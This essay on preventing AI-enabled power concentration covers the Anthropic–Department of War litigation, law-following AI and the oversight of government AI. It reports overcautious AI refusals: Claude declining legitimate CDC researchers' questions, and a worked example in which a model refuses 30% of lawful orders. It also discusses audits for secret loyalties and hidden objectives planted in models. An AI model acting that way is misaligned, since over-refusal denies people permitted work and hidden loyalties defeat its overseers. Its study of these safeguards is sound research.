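Consent may be easier to get than the argument suggests. 80,000 Hours points out that most of today's powerful people would lose if a rival took control. If five companies each had an equal chance of building the decisive AI system, controls that stopped the winner from taking control would protect each chief executive from the other four. A self-interested executive could therefore reasonably accept them. This reasoning weakens once one company is clearly ahead, which is a good reason to agree on the controls early.

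Laws can also fail as controls. A legislature may repeal a disclosure duty that its leaders find inconvenient, or the officials responsible for enforcing it may stop bringing cases.

Many governance controls cannot work without technical ones. If a ministry must disclose which model it uses, someone has to be able to verify the disclosure using hashes, logs or an audit. 80,000 Hours ends its list of policies worth advocating with all the technical measures it listed earlier, each of which a government could require by law.

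Governance can force a company's leaders to accept a technical control, and that control can show outsiders whether the leaders are obeying. Neither kind of control does much to restrain a head of government who has already captured the courts and the legislature. The premise that societies can impose governance controls where they cannot impose technical ones is therefore too simple.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

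The best-documented test so far is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. The Department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

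Anthropic had relaxed its usual rules for this work. The Department could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software, see how the Department used the model, or alter the model after delivering it. Claude Gov had a monitor that recorded risk scores, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

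In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. He said the Department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

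Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Some agencies began to comply the same day. On 4 March the Department formally notified Anthropic that it had designated the company a supply chain risk. That morning, the official whose memorandum justified the designation had emailed Amodei about their draft contract and told him they were "very close".

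Anthropic sued in two courts because the Department had relied on two statutes, and the courts reached different results.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit), 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct can create a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the statute require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
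| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | The court struck down the designation and the wider bans | The Department may exclude Claude from its own supply chain |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. She accepted that the Department could choose another supplier, but not that it could use the broader measures to punish a critic. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

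The appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Department. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work, as reported in the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after delivery, but according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

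The majority also relied on past refusals. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Steptoe, says that Claude had declined to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, and that the Department feared for soldiers' lives if a model refused during an operation. The record in the California case showed that the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

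Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Karen Henderson, in dissent, read the statute as covering deliberate subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* quotes a spokesperson saying the Department has stopped using Anthropic's products. The California ruling still protects the company from the wider bans. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged them to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.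 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the court to grant this one because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### What the dispute means for the argument

Anthropic's limits were a governance control, but they had the same weakness as a technical one. They restrained the Department only while it agreed to them, and Anthropic could not check whether it was complying. When the Department no longer agreed, it could turn to other suppliers. Having several suppliers helps an army guard against secret loyalties, but it also makes it easier for the army's leaders to drop a developer that objects to their plans.

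The Constitution worked better because it did not depend on the government's consent. A judge declared much of the President's order unlawful, but her judgment came six months after the order, and agencies had begun cutting Anthropic off within hours. In April the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed one company's financial losses against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war. Courts may be too slow to stop a seizure of power that takes weeks, even if they eventually rule against it.

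The appeals court's decision could also weaken technical controls. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that, on the majority's reading, the way a company trains a model can create a supply chain risk even if the company can no longer access the model. The Department might use the same reasoning to exclude any developer that sold it a model trained to refuse certain orders. The court did not decide whether that reasoning would apply to a model that refused only illegal orders, so developers do not know how much the law would protect them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that would not send staff into a war zone without adequate protection would also count as a risk.

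The Department had a serious argument too. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, agrees with Judge Lin that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking national security. But he objects to a supplier of essential military technology keeping control over lawful uses of it. This objection matters to anyone worried about oligarchy, because a company that could disable an army's AI would itself have dangerous power. According to undisputed evidence, Anthropic had no such ability, but another company might.

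The official memorandum behind the designation warned that the Department would be operating a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors, a concern close to secret loyalty. Any caution this justifies should extend to every supplier, not only Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Department and outside cloud companies already test each new Claude model before approving it, and that the government had not explained why those tests were inadequate. An independent audit of every supplier's models would address the danger more directly than excluding one supplier.

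Legislation could settle the original disagreement better than a contract. A promise to use AI only for lawful purposes offers little protection where the law does not yet address what the technology can do. If Congress set limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, they would apply no matter which company the Department chose, and elected representatives would have made the decision. The limits would still depend on the executive obeying them, so legislators and judges would need a way to see how the Department used its models.

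### What developers promise about power

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, asks Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed. Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, it should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process or through fraud and coercion, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society is one of a few things that Claude must never do, whatever its instructions.

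OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In the versions published in late 2025, the company promised not to let its models be used for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic life. The Model Spec also bars models from pursuing OpenAI's revenue as a goal in itself. It covers several harms a dictator might inflict, but it gives a model less help in deciding whether someone's claim to power is legitimate.

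The company that writes each document can also rewrite it. Anthropic promises that Claude will refuse even Anthropic, but this restrains the company only while its leaders keep training models that way. The constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. Governments and company insiders are the most likely users of such models. Longview Philanthropy wants developers to publish the specifications of models meant for government, military or internal use, so that outsiders would at least know when the rules were different.

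Anthropic has already shown that a developer can withdraw a safety commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that in February the company dropped its years-old pledge to pause development of more powerful models if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, though it committed to publishing safety roadmaps and risk reports. The change may have been sensible, since a company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead, but no outsider had the power to stop it.

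Investors now have a larger say in what Anthropic does. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, and that the company says its exclusion from military work has cost it billions of dollars in business. Shareholders could press it to accept terms that its founders refused. They could also make it harder for one executive to change policy in secret, because public companies must disclose more.

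### The White House accord, the European Union and California

Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. Outside auditors could be valuable if the companies let them examine their most capable internal models. But a company can leave the accord whenever it likes, so the accord does not solve the consent problem.

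The European Union's AI Act comes much closer. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. In terms of the table, the Commission can insist on an audit even if the head of the company does not want one. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

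The Act has two large gaps for this purpose. It does not apply to AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not restrain a head of government who wanted an obedient army. Its rules for general-purpose models mainly cover models that companies put on the market, so an executive who privately used a more capable internal model could largely escape them.

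The code of practice that accompanies the Act asks developers of the most capable models to assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Concentration of power is not one of the four. An investigation into manipulation or loss of control might still uncover a hidden loyalty.

Two Californian bills introduced in 2025 took different approaches to outside checks. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a channel for reporting their misconduct. SB 813, as first introduced, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Registration makes dishonest auditors easier to identify, but it does not oblige developers to hire honest ones. Certification gives developers a reason to accept scrutiny, though a chief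 executive who wanted to hide something could forgo the legal protection.

### How many of these measures address concentrated power

Only the developers' model policies and Anthropic's two contract limits address uses of AI that could help someone take or abuse power over a society. Anthropic's constitution is the most explicit of these, but the company can amend it. The contract limits led to what Stead and Hobbs call a "warning shot". The Department no longer uses Claude, so it no longer has to observe them.

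The other measures have wider purposes. The pause pledge was about the safety of more powerful models, and the accord, the European rules and the Californian bills concern AI safety in general. They could still help, because an auditor who can examine a model for one danger can examine it for another. But auditors would also have to be required to look for secret loyalties and illegitimate control, and their access would have to extend to internal models.

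Refusals and audits mostly make power harder to acquire, and limits on surveillance restrict one way of using it against people. None of these measures provides a way for a society to recover after a small group has taken control, or gives an independent body a secure right to examine the AI systems that a head of government uses.

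## Which research directions look most valuable

Few of the controls that governments and developers adopted up to 2026 targeted concentrated power, so much of the useful work still consists of proposals. The fullest public list is in Longview Philanthropy's 2026 call for applications, which names twelve priority areas without ranking them. Ten of these areas fall into six groups by what they protect, though the grouping is not Longview's.

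| What the work protects | Priority areas | Example of a project |
|---|---|---|
| The integrity of models | Secret loyalties; company policies | Logs of training data that auditors can check |
| Government use of AI | Law-following AI; oversight of AI in government | A channel through which a government's AI can report illegal requests |
| Limits on force and surveillance | Autonomous weapons; mass surveillance | Chains of command that avoid centralised control |
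| The economy | Political economy | Alternatives to nationalising AI development |
| Public knowledge | Monitoring of developments; AI tools for citizens | Tracking secret agreements between governments and developers |
| The spread of compute | Building compute in democracies | Research on how the location of data centres affects power |

The other two areas, foundational research and field-building, support the others. Longview Philanthropy prefers projects that produce useful results within months and would still make sense if AI kept improving through the rest of the decade.

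### Law-following AI

A soldier or an official can refuse an illegal order. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, should refuse such orders too. A law-following agent would serve the person in charge loyally, but only within the law. The paper calls an agent that is loyal even when ordered to break the law an "AI henchman". *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) treats the question of why AI agents should obey the law at all as part of an emerging field called legal alignment.

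Current AI models can read statutes and judgments in ordinary language, so programmers don't have to translate each law into code, as legal scholars used to assume they would. Such translation is very hard for vague phrases such as "reasonable care". O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that GPT-3.5 earned no grade above a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. But exam questions state the facts, whereas an AI agent in a ministry may get them from the person giving the illegal order.

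O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the risk with a prisoner who needs daily medicine to save his eyesight. The warden wants to punish him for a disrespectful remark, so he forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine, and the prisoner's sight is permanently damaged. In the United States, the prisoner can sue the warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent ran the prison and forged the same note, the prisoner would have nobody to sue. The agent is not a legal person, the medical staff believed the note, and in this example the state is immune from lawsuits. Money would not restore the prisoner's sight in either case, but the risk of being sued gives a human warden a reason to obey the law.

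*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, assumes that those people have an independent duty to obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues would impose similar duties on AI agents and keep them out of sensitive government jobs until they pass tests of how reliably they follow the law. O'Keefe and colleagues are much less sure what private companies should have to do, because a licensing system could slow innovation and restrict personal freedom. To enforce the duties indirectly, they suggest that courts could cancel regulations issued by an AI henchman and that the government could run its AI agents only on chips that reject uncertified agents.

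O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that it would be wise to keep AI agents out of government altogether, although that would be a simpler safeguard. They argue that agents could improve public services, officials may need AI to monitor other AI, and rival countries would probably use AI anyway.

More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. They disagreed about how well lawsuits would restrain companies that use AI agents. But few disputed that lawsuits would deter a government's AI agents less than they deter its human officials, according to O'Keefe and colleagues. The case for law-following AI is therefore strongest inside governments, where an agent that breaks the law would also be most useful to someone planning a coup.

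### An order that looks lawful

Suppose a minister tells the AI system that pays welfare benefits to suspend payments in the regions that vote for the opposition. He cites an emergency statute and attaches an opinion from the government's lawyers, but the AI predicts that a court would strike the order down. Longview Philanthropy lists this kind of case among the open questions. Should a model refuse an order that is valid on its face, or obey because its prediction could be wrong?

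If the AI obeys, a court might restore the payments only after the next election. If it relies on its own reading of the law, it might reach conclusions that no judge would share, and every copy would act on them at once. O'Keefe and colleagues, like Davidson, find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule, because this ties its decisions to a human institution.

When the agent predicts how a court would rule, it must not assume that it could bribe the judge, hide evidence or persuade the president to pardon it. American federal courts sometimes have to make a similar prediction about how a state's highest court would interpret state law, and they should not base it on a belief that one of its judges takes bribes. A harder problem is that many rules that bind a government are unlikely ever to come before a court, so the agent would have no rulings to predict.

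An agent that can accurately predict how a court would rule on an order still needs a threshold for how certain to be before it refuses. In a simple model, a court would strike down the order with probability *p*, obeying an unlawful order does harm *U*, and refusing a lawful one does harm *R*. Refusing does less expected harm when *p* × *U* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *R*, which is the same as *p* being greater than *R*/(*R* + *U*).

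If the two harms are equal, the agent should refuse only when it thinks the order is more likely than not to be unlawful. If the order is to fire on a crowd, *U* might be nineteen times *R*, and the agent should refuse if it sees more than a 5% chance that the order is unlawful. On a battlefield, where a refusal could leave soldiers undefended, *R* may be larger. Somebody has to choose these values in advance, and the choice is political as well as technical. In the welfare case, the agent might also be able to keep paying until a judge has looked at the order.

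Whoever interprets the law for AI agents would have great power over them. An American president can issue legal interpretations that bind the whole executive branch, usually through Justice Department lawyers. An AI system that had to accept those interpretations would give little protection against the president, but a statute requiring it to ignore them might unconstitutionally intrude on the president's authority. O'Keefe and colleagues leave that question open.

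Judges could also misuse the power or make mistakes with it. If a single district judge could change how every law-following agent in the country behaved, judges would face intense pressure. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. If one judge in ten would give an eccentric ruling, a three-judge panel would have about a 3% chance of including at least two who would.

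Law-following AI also does not stop a leader who gains power legally, or one who controls the legislature and can rewrite the law. Davidson and colleagues point out that planting a secret loyalty may not currently be illegal, so legislators or developers would have to forbid it separately.

Agents that obey the law too strictly could also cause trouble. Legislators often write rules without expecting full enforcement, and some disobedience helps the law to change. In their workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues add that an agent might learn that men commit more violent crimes than women and start refusing requests from men that it would accept from women. They therefore recommend starting with a policy that prevents the worst outcomes and leaves courts and legislators to repair the rest, since it matters far more that an agent respects the constitution and the law against murder than that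 it never jaywalks.

### Oversight of government AI

People outside the government need to be able to find out whether its AI obeys the law. The Institute for Law & AI's research agenda, *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (also published by Lawfare), describes a president who commands coordinated, obedient AI agents instead of overseeing a fragmented bureaucracy. It argues that AI naturally favours the executive because data centres and model weights are easier to control centrally than the skills of millions of people, and because a president can act with a unity that Congress lacks.

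Longview Philanthropy suggests requiring agencies to keep chat logs and agent traces (logs of the steps an AI agent took) as official records. Investigators could then establish who gave an order and what the agent did, even if no human official was involved who could testify. But an archive of everything that officials and citizens had told the government's AI would be useful to a secret police force, so Longview also wants limits on the purposes the records can be used for and judicial control over access to them.

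Davidson and colleagues note that reviewing logs afterwards helps most when a plotter needs many harmful responses from a model, but a single order to armed robots could cause harm before anyone checked the log.

Governments can use procurement to set conditions on AI systems before they buy them. Davidson and colleagues recommend that the armed forces use several suppliers, that government AI not serve partisan interests, and that both sides of a contract be able to veto especially dangerous uses. The rule against partisan use would need careful drafting, since every elected government legitimately uses its officials to carry out its programme. Davidson and colleagues also thought contracts promising because a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own, but Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War showed that a government can switch suppliers instead. Research on model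 laws for procurement, which would set the same terms for every supplier, therefore looks more useful than research on better contracts.

Legislators also need staff who can interpret the records. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warns that many existing tests don't suit AI agents because they leave out how agents interact with other systems. An oversight body that reports to the legislature would be safer from the people it investigates than one inside the executive branch, where President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general at once, as the Niskanen Center's *Oversight is good news for state capacity* recounts.

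Longview Philanthropy would fund AI tools that help legislators and judges keep up with the volume of material, including in defence and intelligence. It is also interested in auditing systems that protect privacy. For example, an inspector might ask whether an agency had searched for any member of parliament and get a reliable answer without reading the agency's files.

### Autonomous weapons and surveillance

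As AI replaces military decision-makers, fewer people control more force. Longview Philanthropy worries that each of them becomes a single point of failure, since any one of them could misuse the weapons or be compromised by an enemy. It is less interested in current disputes about drones than in future forces that are much more autonomous. Davidson and colleagues propose passing orders through several officials or requiring approval from several senior ones, so that no one person commands enough military AI for a coup. Judges might also have a veto.

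Requiring more approvals makes a coup harder but also slows legitimate defence. Suppose three officials act independently, and each has a 5% chance of joining a coup and a 90% chance of answering in time during an attack. If all three must approve an order, a coup has about a 0.01% chance of getting its approvals, but the army can respond in time to only 73% of attacks. If any two can approve it, the figures are 0.7% and 97%. An army could require all three for operations on its own soil and any two for defence against missiles.

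International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, offers only partial guidance. It regulates how armies use weapons more than how engineers design them. O'Keefe and colleagues report that autonomous weapons may need more design rules, because their operators can't supervise every decision. They also warn that a weapon could endanger the soldiers relying on it if it wrongly refused to attack a lawful target. Humanitarian law is also not meant to settle who may command an army at home, so national legislatures would have to write most of the rules that prevent a coup.

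Model statutes on surveillance are draft laws that legislators could adopt with few changes. Longview Philanthropy thinks near-total surveillance may already be possible in rich countries with existing hardware, because AI can analyse data that governments and businesses have collected but never had the staff to examine. A law that regulates only data collection would therefore miss much of the danger.

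A useful draft would also limit what officials may look for in data they already hold. It might let the police search for a named suspect with a judge's permission, but forbid them to compile a list of everyone who attended a protest. It would have to cover data that agencies get from private cameras and commercial brokers. Longview Philanthropy suggests making governments disclose what they buy from brokers. Clear limits would help officials and judges recognise abuse early, though none of this would restrain a government that ignores its courts.

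### Where the proposals agree

Davidson and colleagues divide their safeguards into rules for how people may use AI, technical measures to enforce them, and steps that help several groups resist a plot. Researchers at two small organisations, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI, have drawn up their own lists.

Like Longview Philanthropy, they all want audits that could expose hidden loyalties and a way to stop any one person or machine from directing force alone. Longview, Davidson's group and EuroSafeAI also favour law-following AI. Longview and Formation Research recommend new surveillance laws, and they pay more attention to the economy and public knowledge than Davidson's group does. EuroSafeAI's work includes building models with different allegiances so that each can check the others.

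The groups read and cite one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent opinions would be. Still, people with different skills, from moral philosophy to machine learning, have found the same few safeguards worth pursuing.

The groups have also described what good audits would need. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025) in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. Teams with access to the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. Davidson and colleagues would ideally let auditors see the code's history too. They also recommend splitting model development between teams. If one team writes the rules for a model's behaviour, a second turns them into training data and a third trains the model, no single person can easily plant a loyalty.

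Davidson and colleagues also make some proposals that go beyond the shared list. They propose that AI that is good at hacking should first help secure armies, developers and essential services, and that weapons research that relies on powerful AI should have substantial government oversight. These rules address the routes in which someone hacks an automated army or secretly builds a private one.

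### Ranking the directions

Five criteria seem most relevant for ranking the research directions: how many of the routes to power a direction would block, whether it works when the people in charge resist, whose agreement it needs, how soon it would yield results, and how easily someone could misuse it. The table scores three of the directions on each criterion, from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). The scores are rough judgements.

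| Criterion | Oversight of government AI | Audits for secret loyalties | Law-following AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes it could block | Armies that obey one leader, secret loyalties, elected leaders who dismantle checks (3) | Secret loyalties (1) | Armies that obey one leader, private forces, illegal steps by elected leaders (3) |
| If those in charge resist | Works if courts and legislators have their own access (2) | Fails unless a law guarantees access (1) | Fails unless somebody else decides which models the government may run (1) |
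| Agreement it needs | Legislators, and usually the head of government (1) | Developers, or a buyer who insists (2) | Developers, or a buyer who insists (2) |
| Time to useful results | Years for new laws (1) | Months for experiments (3) | Months for tests, longer for the legal questions (2) |
| Safety from misuse | Records could help surveillance, but a law can restrict their use (2) | A state could use its access to control training (2) | Whoever interprets the law could steer every agent (1) |
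| Total | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The three directions tie when the criteria are weighted equally, so their order depends on which criteria matter most. If resistance counts double, oversight leads with 11 and the others have 10 each. If speed counts double, audits lead with 12, followed by law-following AI with 11 and oversight with 10.

Resistance deserves extra weight because the people best placed to stage an AI-enabled coup could also remove most safeguards. On that basis, oversight of government AI comes first. Audits and law-following AI would also bind a head of government only if someone outside his control could insist on them. Audits come second because a model with a secret loyalty could behave lawfully in every test and break the law later. Law-following AI comes third, although it has the most developed legal argument.

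Someone who expects AI to automate AI research within two years should probably put audits first, since few legislatures would act in time. Davidson and colleagues think many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity appeared, so even safeguards that a determined leader could remove might prevent most attempts. If they are right, resistance to removal deserves less weight and the faster technical work deserves more.

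Rules for the command of autonomous weapons come fourth. They would block one of the most dangerous routes, though that route is not open yet. The work could become urgent quickly, because armies are rapidly rewriting their doctrine, according to Longview Philanthropy. Surveillance statutes come fifth. They mostly restrict what rulers can do with power they already have, though they would also protect the judges and opponents who might stop an elected leader from taking more. Lawyers can draft them without guessing at what they will regulate, because the technology already exists.

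Research on the economy comes next. It is the main direction that addresses an oligarchy forming without a coup, so it belongs near the top for anyone who thinks that outcome is more likely than a seizure of power. It ranks lower here because new systems of taxation or ownership need broad political agreement and would take many years to test.

Monitoring and better public information make every other safeguard more effective, but they don't directly stop anyone from seizing power. Longview Philanthropy hopes AI could give every journalist, judge and legislative aide something like an expert research team, but it doubts the market will supply such tools on its own. These tools could also mislead their users if a developer or government secretly biased them.

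Building compute in several allied democracies ranks last. It could prevent one country from dominating the rest, but it does little to protect the citizens of a democracy from their own leaders. It also requires huge investment, and a government could seize the data centres on its territory.

### Questions that researchers could answer now

A valuable oversight project would test which records let a legislature's investigators detect illegal orders. Researchers could simulate an agency in which AI agents complete 10,000 tasks, and hide 20 illegal instructions among them. One group of investigators would see full agent traces, another would see summaries, and a third would see only the final decisions. The researchers would try to identify the smallest set of records that exposed most of the illegal instructions, and report how many hours the investigators' search took and how much private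 information it revealed. Legislators could then require agencies by law to keep those records. The experiment would not need any government's cooperation.

Auditors need to know how their chance of finding a secret loyalty changes with the access they have. One team could plant loyalties in some models and leave others untouched, while separate teams audit them with different levels of access. The study should report both missed loyalties and false alarms, and it would need many trials. Even if auditors found the loyalty in all 30 compromised models, their true miss rate could still be almost 10%. With these results, lawmakers could require the least access that reliably works, which developers would find easier to accept than a demand for full access.

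Researchers could similarly test whether law-following AI can tell orders that courts struck down from orders that courts upheld, when both came with a plausible legal justification. They could use real cases decided after a model's training ended, so that the outcomes were not in its training data. They could also change the rank of the person giving the order, or leave out an inconvenient fact, to see whether the model's answer changes.

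To be useful, a test of whether AI models refuse unlawful orders must report how often they refuse lawful orders as well as how often they obey unlawful ones. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 orders are unlawful, and a model refuses 90% of the unlawful orders and 30% of the lawful ones. It would refuse 9 unlawful orders and 297 lawful ones, and officials would soon demand a more obedient system. If a model refused only 1% of lawful orders, it would refuse about 10 of them.

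Researchers could compare proposed chains of command for autonomous weapons by how many people would have to conspire to turn a tenth of the force against the government. A war game could measure that number and how much each chain of command would delay the response to a foreign attack. A useful result would be one that required a much larger conspiracy to subvert without greatly slowing the country's defense.

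Lawyers could test a draft surveillance law in a similar way. One group would write the law, and another would play an agency trying to monitor the political opposition without technically breaking that law. The drafters could then fix each clause the second group got around before the text reached a legislature.

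## Surveys, estimates and objections: how high a priority this is

People deciding whether money and talent should go to preventing an AI-enabled oligarchy or to preventing pandemics rely on expert opinion, head counts and rough estimates of probability. Tests and court cases can show whether a particular safeguard works, but they can't settle that choice.

### What surveys of experts show

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. More than half thought that authoritarian control of populations warranted "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and more than half thought the same about AI worsening inequality.

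The worry is therefore common well beyond the few dozen people who study extreme power concentration. But a respondent worried about authoritarian control may be thinking of the facial recognition that dictatorships already use, not of a coup or a permanent regime. People can also reasonably be extremely concerned about something unlikely, so we can't read these answers as probabilities.

The survey's forecasts depend heavily on how questions are worded. In the journal version of the paper, respondents gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. 80,000 Hours notes that the corresponding date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later, though the two questions describe nearly the same achievement. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, so the gap is more likely to come from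 how people understood the questions than from who took part. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought* reports the newest edition, from 2024.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) compared this danger with others in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they ran a three-round Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. The 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over the next five years, and power centralisation was among the five with the highest expected severity. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if companies and governments carried on as usual. With practical safeguards in place, only five risks stayed above 10%, including power centralisation.

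The experts' 10% estimate is for a catastrophic outcome by 2030, which need not be lock-in. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses (less than 0.1% of a year's world output), or comparable harm to institutions, such as "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equivalent, and that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

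The probabilities are also hard to believe when taken together. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 85%. The risks overlap, so the experts need not have believed the overall chance was that high, but their answers are more useful for ranking the risks than for estimating how likely each one is.

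The experts thought that AI users and the general public were most vulnerable to these risks, while developers and governments were most responsible for addressing them. Saeri and colleagues warn that this gives the responsible parties poor incentives. The incentives are even worse for power centralisation, because some of the people responsible for preventing it could gain from it.

### How 80,000 Hours changed its ranking

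Benjamin Hilton wrote the first profile of stable totalitarianism for 80,000 Hours in September 2022. Stephen Clare replaced it with a fuller article in 2024, which 80,000 Hours introduced to readers that August in *Why Orwell would hate AI*. Clare's article rated the problem "somewhat less of a priority" than the organisation's top problems, because a regime would have to dominate much of the world and then remove every threat to its rule.

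In June 2025 the organisation 80,000 Hours placed AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its list. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explains that the organisation wanted to focus on the scenarios it thought most likely to be severe and urgent, including some that were not totalitarian in the traditional sense. Later that year, Hadshar's broader profile gave extreme power concentration the highest priority rating. A copy of the list in Small Wars Journal (2026) puts power concentration second, behind AI systems that seek power for themselves and ahead of engineered pandemics.

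Much of this rise came from a change in what the organisation was ranking. The 2024 article on stable totalitarianism contains a rough calculation for the next century:

- a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible
- a 25% chance that somebody then tries to achieve it
- a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds

Multiplied together, these probabilities give about 0.3%. But the chance that somebody makes such an attempt is 6.25%, about twenty times as high. A profile that also counts partial or temporary successes will therefore rank the problem higher, even without new evidence about whether a regime could last forever. The prospect of human-level AI by 2030 also made the problem seem more urgent.

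Hadshar's forum post, *New 80k problem profile*, describes the newer profile as an interim overview. Some people in the field worry mainly about one ruler, while others also worry about a few thousand people with unchecked power. They disagree about whether company executives or heads of state are the greater danger, and about whether power could become this concentrated without anyone deliberately seeking it. Hadshar suspects that people losing the ability to understand events is very important, but she found surprisingly little analysis of how this might happen. She bases her conviction that extreme power concentration would be bad mostly on common sense and a dislike of a universe with a single dominant actor, and she admits that this is "very woolly".

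80,000 Hours still advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. There are few jobs, nobody yet knows which projects should have many people working on them, and a badly executed plan could do harm. For someone well placed to contribute, it thinks working on the problem is "pretty likely" to be the best option. Its advice to most people is compatible with the high rating, because a problem can be extremely important before there is useful work for many people to do.

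### How many people and how much money

In 2022 and 2024 the organisation knew of nobody working full-time on stable totalitarianism. The few dozen people it counted in late 2025 worked on the broader problem of AI-enabled power concentration, so the increase is partly due to the wider scope of the count. By comparison, 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control.

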